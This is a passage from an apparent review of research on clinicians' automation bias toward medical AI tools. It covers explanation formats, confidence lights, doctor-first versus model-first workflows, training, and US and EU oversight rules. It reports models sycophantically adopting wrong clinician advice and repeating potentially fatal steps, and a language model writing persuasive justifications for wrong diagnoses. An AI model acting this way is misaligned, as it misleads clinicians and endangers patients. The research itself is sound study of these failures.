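The study also can't show whether citations are better than no citations, because every physician saw them every time. Physicians had to read and rate each passage, whereas a busy doctor may never open the link. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passage.

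### Explanations of skin photographs

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested prose explanations with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In this study, image classifiers made the diagnoses. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, received each diagnosis and wrote an explanation for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Some participants saw these explanations, while others saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or only the diagnosis and its confidence.

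Lay people judged whether each of 12 photographed moles was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The prediction was right for ten moles and wrong for two. The table shows the change in the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What came with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
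| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Language-model explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They also produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the predictions were usually right. If the tool had been wrong in a share q of cases, the extra benefit and the extra harm of the explanations would have cancelled out when

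4.8 × (1 − q) = 6.5 × q

This gives a q of about 0.42. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the explanations for any reasonably good tool, even though they made each error more harmful. (The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.035.)

GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs. More often, it applied the usual warning signs of melanoma to features that were unclear or only partly present. For example, it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by saying that one half of a mole didn't match the other. Lay people trusted such explanations even when dermatologists rated them poor.

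### Did the physicians really resist wrong advice?

The physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever information came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training.

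This is plausible, but the physicians had few right answers to lose. Each saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions. If their unaided accuracy on those photographs was also 11.5%, there were only about

153 × 2.5 × 0.115 ≈ 44

right answers for wrong predictions to overturn, spread across four kinds of display. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered the average at all.

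Zewe also reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. Their gain with language-model explanations was 8.1 points smaller, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). But the explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with language-model explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a dermatologist.

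The timing of the AI's advice may also have mattered. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if all their right answers were on photographs where the AI was right. Among physicians who received language-model explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first.

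The evidence for that is thin. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. Seeing the advice first also did not significantly change physicians' final accuracy.

The measure itself confuses deference with difficulty. Suppose a physician ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly. If the AI was wrong on two of them, the chance that she would miss both is

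0.885² ≈ 0.78

so she would probably count as deferential despite ignoring the advice. This also weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and were deferential more often than the physicians. The students may have relied more on the AI, or they may simply have known less about skin disease.

Results have also varied among dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased clinicians' trust in the tool and confidence in their diagnoses but did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. This average gain could have come from participants accepting more correct predictions, rejecting more wrong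 ones, or both.

### Three formats of advice for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of an explanation matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case, which produced 2,020 assessments. A control group of 24 worked without a language model, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

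| Format of advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Gain over the control group (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

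The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those shown a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis, so comparing the two groups doesn't support this conclusion. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from the cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. It was right on 16 cases in this format and 15 in the plain one, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often with step-by-step reasoning (91–94%) than without it (81–90%).

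Radiologists also paid little attention to whether the explanation was sound. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was right and 94% when it was wrong. Perhaps they recognized the disease on the scan and didn't need the explanation.

The list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list look complete, so doctors stop considering others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

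GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the format itself. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Participants' accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without advice. The step-by-step format had no significant advantage. But judging from the percentages, this analysis probably covered only eight cases, and it left out those where the format was most likely to matter. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

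### Why physicians seem resistant in one study and vulnerable in another

The difference is partly due to the tasks. The physicians in the CORA study chose from a short list of options in their own field, so a wrong answer from CORA was always one they had just considered. The physicians in Xu's study were generalists who had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and most couldn't do it alone.

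The type of evidence may matter too. If a physician disagrees with GPT-4V's description of a rash's border as sharp, she can check the photograph. She can't check a textbook passage about an unfamiliar treatment against anything in front of her. This might make a citation harder to reject than an explanation, but neither study compared the two. Even visible evidence may not help. In Jabbour's study, heat maps did not clearly reduce the harm from biased predictions.

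The studies also measured different things. In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer in about 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong and they had been right. They had initially been right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or 52%, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those decisions by about

0.35 × 52 ≈ 18 points

If Xu's physicians had given up right answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen by only

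0.35 × 11.5 ≈ 4 points

which would be hard to detect with two or three wrong predictions per physician. The same susceptibility to wrong advice could therefore look serious in one study and go unnoticed in the other.

The radiology experiment counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's wrong one. As in the study of simulated consultations, some of these matches would have happened without the advice, so the 30% figure can't show how many radiologists the advice misled.

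## What brings clinicians' trust closer to a tool's accuracy?

A useful remedy makes clinicians doubt a tool's wrong answers more than its right ones. It is easy to make them trust the tool less overall, but most of a good tool's advice is right, so doctors who doubt all of it may lose more than they gain. Researchers have tried warnings, displays of uncertainty, changes to the order of work, and training. Warnings attached to individual answers have the best evidence so far, though it comes mainly from one trial.

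### What extra doubt can cost

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept more of their own right answers when they saw no passage that supported CORA's answer, but they also accepted fewer of its corrections. Overall, they accepted 64.3% of CORA's 171 corrections (RAIR) and kept 64.6% of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted (RSR). When they saw no supporting passage, RSR was 92% and RAIR was 34%.

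Suppose a warning had made the physicians treat every answer as sceptically as they treated the ones that seemed unsupported. They would have kept

48 × (0.92 − 0.646) ≈ 13

more right answers, but they would have missed

171 × (0.643 − 0.34) ≈ 52

corrections. Their accuracy would have fallen from 82.6% to about 77%. With these numbers, a remedy has to raise RSR by about 3.6 points for every point of RAIR that it costs. (A hospital might still accept lower average accuracy if the errors it avoided were the most dangerous ones.)

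General warnings seem to make people doubt a tool in general. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a 500-person experiment on seeking health information, telling participants about the risks of language models lowered their trust but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on one. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, again without becoming surer when to use it. The experiment measured how confident people were in deciding, not how well they decided, but its results give no sign that a general warning helps people tell good answers from bad.

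### A traffic light for each answer

A warning about a particular answer could work better if it appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. They randomized 72 physicians, all with AI training, into two groups. Both groups worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, but the advice for three vignettes contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

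One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light. The physicians who saw these two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, since the benchmark score is the same for every vignette and doesn't indicate which three contain errors. But the score might have made physicians more careful throughout. A trial with four groups, shown neither cue, only the light, only the score, or both, would separate the cues' effects.

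The overall score also combines vignettes with right and wrong advice, and the cues' value in practice depends on how much of the gain comes from each type. The table shows three hypothetical splits that produce the same 7.6-point gain, and what each would mean for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, if physicians responded to each answer in the same way.

| Effect when the advice is right | Effect when the advice is wrong | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
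|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | +10.2 | +7.6 | +5.3 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the last row, the cues would help in the trial but do harm in the clinic. Some of the gain probably came from the vignettes with errors. If it had all come from the other three vignettes, scores on those would have had to rise by 15.2 points. In the group's earlier trial, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, so similar physicians would have needed a perfect score to improve that much.

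### When all the raters make the same mistake

To set the light, the software averages three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that gave the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is in between.

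Averaging can hide one model's low confidence. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 85%, two models are 100% confident and the third is 60% confident, the average is 87% and the light is orange. The light would turn red only if the third model's confidence fell below 55%.

A more serious problem arises when no model objects. Suppose each rater misses one error in five. If they missed errors independently, all three would miss the same one only

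0.2³ = 0.8%

of the time. Now suppose that one error in ten fools every model, and that each model also misses about 11% of the rest on its own. Each still misses about one in five, but all three now miss the same error about

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%

of the time, or more than ten times as often.

Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, models choosing among those at random would match a third of the time. The models tested matched substantially more often, particularly when they came from the same company or were both accurate. Replacing the raters with better models might therefore make their errors less common but more similar.

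*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem outside medicine. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Missing information could also mislead all the raters at once. If the doctor leaves out the chest-pain patient's back pain, all three might rate acute coronary syndrome as certain, and the light would be green. She would then have less reason to look for a torn aorta than if there were no light. The designers kept the standard safety warning on the screen even with a green light, but it appears with every answer.

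The trial may also have made the light look more accurate than it would be in practice, because GPT-5.1 was rating errors that the researchers had planted. In a clinic, it would have to detect errors in answers it had just generated, and it is likely to rate its own errors as plausible.

The light also requires three more model runs for each answer, and a hospital may have to send patient details to several companies. A green light needs complete certainty from all three raters, so many correct answers would probably get an orange light. Doctors might learn to ignore orange, as they already ignore many drug alerts.

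### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

One rating for a whole answer doesn't show a doctor which part to check. An answer might name the right drug but the wrong dose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking smaller parts of an answer helps. The 192 participants, all in the United States and none with a medical job, saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong.

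A quarter of the participants saw plain answers. Another quarter saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Others saw either a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, or text with a darker red background behind words with lower token probabilities. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answer right |
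|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Percentage for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Shading words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, about equally for right and wrong answers. Participants trusted the model more without becoming better at judging it. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as verified, although the high token probability of those words meant only that the model was likely to choose them.

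Participants who saw percentages for each step checked less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for participants who saw plain answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display let participants judge the answer without outside sources. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, so checking less did no measurable harm here. But a doctor who stops checking because she sees a percentage is relying on it to be right.

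The model's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help. The researchers didn't select answers with good estimates because they wanted to test what current methods produce. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence, so a better-calibrated model might make the same displays useful. Doctors might also use the displays differently, since they can often tell whether an uncertain step matters.

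### Asking doctors to judge the tool

A simpler idea is to have doctors stop and ask themselves whether the tool is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) describes a test of this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. The tool, AI Monshin, takes a patient's history on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. It isn't a chatbot, so its output has no persuasive prose.

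Each physician saw the history and a list of possible diagnoses for 20 cases, and suggested up to three diagnoses for each case. The list included the correct diagnosis in exactly half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the published interval seems to run from about 4 points higher accuracy with the added question to 13 points lower.

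The question gave physicians no new information about the tool, and they answered it poorly. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their diagnosis was right in 54.5% of the cases where they judged the list correctly and, the published percentages imply, in only about 21% of the others.

Sakamoto and colleagues report that accurate judgements of the tool contributed significantly to accurate diagnoses. But knowing the diagnosis could also make it easier to judge the tool. A physician who recognizes pancreatitis can easily see whether the tool listed it, while one who doesn't recognize it can only guess whether the list includes the right diagnosis. If so, asking doctors to calibrate their trust will help least when they can't make the diagnosis themselves, which is when they most need help.

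### Who should go first?

Another remedy is to show the doctor the tool's answer only after she has committed to a diagnosis, so that she has something to compare it with. Xu and colleagues found limited evidence that physicians deferred more to an explanation when they saw it first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied whether 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, gave their own analysis before or after reading an AI model's. The study used the six vignettes and scoring scheme from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered alone, pasted in the case with their answers, read the model's analysis and then revised or kept their answers. The software was also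 supposed to produce a table that compared both opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. But the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16).

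This result doesn't show that seeing the model first made doctors better at catching its errors. The model scored higher than doctors working alone, so deferring to it would usually have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors, and if seeing the model first encourages deference, it will look beneficial in a trial where the model is usually right.

The trial also had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, so some of their later gain could have come from looking at the case again. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in about 36% of cases and fell in 8%, nearly always by one point out of four. These falls are the trial's closest evidence of harm from the model's advice.

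Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the larger gains than in Goh's trial. There is a simpler possible explanation. Their doctors pasted in the whole vignette every time, whereas Goh's doctors typed whatever they liked. They also had more experience, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. (One of the trial's senior authors, Eric Horvitz, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer.)

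### Models repeat what clinicians tell them

Answering first keeps the doctor's judgment independent, but in this trial it may have made the model's answers less independent. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. When the model had already seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's opinion.

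*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect on a larger scale with simulated clinicians. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model listed diagnoses from the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's opinion, with instructions to do its own analysis.

When an expert's opinion included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying the opinion. When the opinion left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

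The misleading opinions also recommended plausible but harmful next steps, some of which doctors had judged potentially fatal. Across 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

The researchers then had the simulated clinician argue with the model. They measured how often a good argument led the model to correct a wrong diagnosis, and how often a bad argument led it to replace a correct diagnosis with a plausible wrong one.

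| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

These measures correspond to RAIR and to the failures that lower RSR, but here the clinician advises the model. GPT-4o agreed with nearly everything, so a doctor could not have taken its agreement as evidence that she was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was hard to mislead but also hard to correct. None of these models was good at both resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice.

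### Keeping both opinions independent

If the model repeats the doctor's view, its agreement is worth much less. Suppose the doctor is right in 75% of cases and the model in 85%, independently of each other. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they name the same wrong diagnosis a quarter of the time. They agree on the right diagnosis in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of cases, and on a wrong one in 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.9%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

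0.638 / (0.638 + 0.009) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose the model simply repeats the doctor's diagnosis half the time and does its own analysis otherwise. They would agree on the right diagnosis in about 69% of cases and on a wrong one in about 13%. Agreement would then mean an 84% chance of being right, not much better than the 75% she started with. (The 99% is itself optimistic, because a case that is hard for the doctor is often hard for the model too.)

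The trade-off disappears if the doctor decides first but doesn't tell the model her diagnosis until it has given its own. She could write down "acute coronary syndrome", enter only the findings in a new chat, and then compare the two diagnoses. If they differed, she could show the model her reasoning and ask for criticism, with its original answer still on the screen. Neither group in Everett's trial worked this way. The model-first doctors hadn't written down a diagnosis of their own, and the doctor-first group pasted theirs into the prompt.

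This method takes extra time. In Everett's trial, doctor-first cases took 57 seconds longer than model-first ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. The method also can't make the model fully independent of the doctor. A doctor who suspects a heart attack may describe the sweating and leave out the back pain, and that choice can affect the model's answer.

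If a clinician does share her view, it helps to sound unsure. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in their reasoning. Without this statement, a misleading opinion reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement closed this gap, and expert opinions still helped the models. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

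A hospital could also run each question many times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the answers. With 20 runs per case, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. This method can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

### Does training help?

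AI literacy courses teach clinicians how language models work and how to question their answers. These courses can make clinicians feel more competent, but there is little evidence on whether they help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents*, which describes a 56-hour course for hospital staff, reports that most evaluations only survey satisfaction, and few measure what people learned or whether they intend to work differently. The systematic review *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* could not combine the results of its studies because they assessed their courses too differently.

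In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course. The study had no comparison group of untrained AI users, so the gain could have come from the AI, the course or practice with the test. The participants were volunteers who had completed both tests, and were probably keener on AI than most doctors. They also rated AI as more accurate afterwards, which brought their trust closer to its accuracy only if they had underrated it before.

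Training may not teach people to spot AI errors well. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after specific training. If half the answers they saw contained errors, guessing would have scored 50%.

None of these studies compared trained clinicians with untrained ones who used the same tool. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reported a randomized trial, but all 60 physicians in it had AI training, as did all those in Qazi's planted-error trial. To find out what training adds, researchers could randomize doctors to take a course before or after a similar test, and have them record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's advice.

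The content of the course probably matters. A lecture on how often models hallucinate may work like a general warning and lower trust in every answer. Practice on dozens of right and wrong answers, with immediate feedback on each, might instead teach doctors which kinds to check. This would take considerable time, since a 20-hour course for 500 doctors adds up to 10,000 hours. Some of the training would also go out of date with the next model, as the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests.

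### Which remedies have the best evidence?

A remedy should help doctors keep their own correct answers when the advice is wrong (raise RSR) without making them much less likely to switch to correct advice when they are wrong (lower RAIR). Measuring either requires doctors' answers from before they saw the advice, which only Everett and colleagues recorded, and in only one of their two groups. The ranking below is therefore partly a judgement about what the other results imply.

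1. **Ratings on individual answers.** Qazi's trial randomized physicians, used a language model's advice and included known errors. It probably shows a rise in RSR. Its effect on RAIR is unknown, and so is the effect of a green light on a wrong answer.
2. **Separate opinions from doctor and model.** Doctors improved after seeing the model's analysis, which suggests a reasonable RAIR, but no trial has shown which order gives the higher RSR. The case for hiding the doctor's diagnosis from the model rests on simulations, although the reasoning is sound and the method costs little.
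3. **Training.** The studies with positive results had no untrained comparison group, so its effects on RAIR and RSR are unknown.
4. **Marking uncertainty within an answer.** In a randomized experiment with lay people, no display made them clearly better at accepting right answers or rejecting wrong ones. Better estimates might change this.
5. **Asking doctors whether the tool is right.** The only trial was small, and the doctors who had to answer the question did slightly worse.
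6. **General warnings.** These lowered trust without making people surer when to rely on a model. They may raise RSR, but probably at the expense of RAIR, which matters more when the tool is usually right.

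## Is it enough to require a clinician to check every answer?

The last safeguard is usually a clinician who reads the AI's answer and decides whether to act on it. US and European law both depend on this check. It catches errors, but neither law ensures that clinicians have the time or alertness to catch most of them.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision support that meets four criteria:

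1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

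The fourth criterion is about whether the software makes review possible, so a tool could meet it even if busy doctors seldom reviewed anything. However, the FDA notes that some developers may need to test their design with users.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to a revision from earlier that month. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software and what data they used. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient information.

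The FDA also says in the guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA previously discussed this limit under the third criterion and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

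The FDA gives an example similar to the case of the man with chest pain: software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA considers this software a device, partly because the decision is urgent. But the criteria depend on the software's intended use. If a company offers a language model as a general medical reference, the model may fall outside the device rules, even though a doctor can type an emergency question into it.

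The guidance gives little help with language models. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of methods that could produce a recommendation, and doesn't discuss generative AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) contrasts this limited coverage with a video in which the FDA's commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI.

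It is therefore unclear what would count as the basis for a language model's answer. In another of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because doctors can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations. A language model can generate reasons and citations, but these may not reflect how it reached the answer. Many chatbots might pass if the FDA accepted a cited guideline as the basis, but few would if it wanted to know what actually influenced the answer.

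The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This is reasonable if the software is well calibrated. An overconfident model might name only acute coronary syndrome when a torn aorta is still quite possible.

### The European duty to stay aware

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

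This duty applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start by a year, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Systems on the market by that date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit particular duties where the medical device rules already give equivalent protection.

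The duty covers AI in devices that need an outside assessment, so it would probably not apply to a general chatbot that no company markets for medical use.

Awareness is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a company's manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a doctor remembers it during a night shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The planted-error trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that even doctors who know about the problem can make these errors. The 2026 amendments also relaxed a separate duty, so companies and hospitals now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

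### How many errors get past the reviewer?

The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the tool and the reviewer:

missed errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so they miss 20. A better tool gets only 10 wrong, but clinicians have become less alert and catch 30%, so they miss seven. Patients are safer with the better tool, even though clinicians catch half the share of errors they did before. The table compares these results with three other invented cases.

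| Tool | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Better tool, less alert clinicians | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Better tool, no checking at all | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Slightly better tool, less alert clinicians | 30 | 30% | 21 |
| Better tool after a faulty update | 50 | 30% | 35 |

With only 10 errors, the better tool would beat the original even if nobody checked its answers. A smaller improvement might not make up for less careful checking, as the fourth row shows.

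The last row is more worrying because clinicians who have relaxed around a good tool may not notice when it gets worse, perhaps because the company changed the model or the hospital started using it for a different group of patients. AHRQ also warns of deskilling, where clinicians gradually lose the ability to do a task without the tool. They would then catch fewer errors even if they became suspicious.

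The comparison also depends on all errors being equally harmful. Patients are worse off with the better tool if its missed errors are, on average, more than about 2.9 times (20/7) as harmful as the original tool's. This could happen if developers fix the common mistakes first and leave the rare, dangerous ones. For example, the original tool's 20 missed errors might include one involving a torn aorta, and the better tool's seven might include three.

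Review can also introduce errors. Suppose clinicians replace 1% of the tool's right answers with wrong ones. With the original tool, they would catch 30 errors and add about 10, so review is worthwhile. With the better tool, they would catch three and still add about 10. If all the errors were equally serious, patients would be better off if clinicians accepted the better tool's answers. A hospital that counts only the errors reviewers catch can't tell which situation it is in.

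### What checking costs

Checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use these tools. Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to answer a question herself, or one minute to read a tool's answer and five to check it properly. The tool saves her no time, so she will probably start to skip the check. AHRQ calls this ironic, because clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get the relief the tool was supposed to bring.

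If she checked one answer in five at random, she would spend two minutes per question on average, but about 40 of the original tool's 50 errors would go unchecked. If she could see token probabilities, and they flagged 28% of answers and 87% of errors, as they did for GPT-4o in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, checking only the flagged answers would take

1 + 0.28 × 5 = 2.4 minutes

per question, and only six or seven of the 50 errors would go unchecked.

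Some answers are also harder for her to check than others. She can look up a dose of aspirin in seconds, but she may need a scan to check that the man with chest pain doesn't have a torn aorta.

Most measurements of checking come from notes and messages, not diagnostic advice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. In one set of notes made by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor can check a note against what she and the patient said, and she often has no known answer to check a diagnosis against. Even in notes, omissions were particularly hard to spot.

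*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a small test of whether physicians notice invented details. Among 50 drafts, the researchers found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is too few to reliably estimate how often physicians catch such mistakes, but it shows that they can miss even a plain factual one.

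Clinicians vary widely in how much they correct AI-drafted notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 141 respondents used software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. Of these, 41% reported correcting nearly all of the documentation, while 16% reported correcting a tenth of it or less. The second group may have had better software, applied lower standards or read less carefully. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and neither could a hospital that only counts edits.

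A tool may not save clinicians time even when they feel that it saves effort. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

### Who should answer for a missed error?

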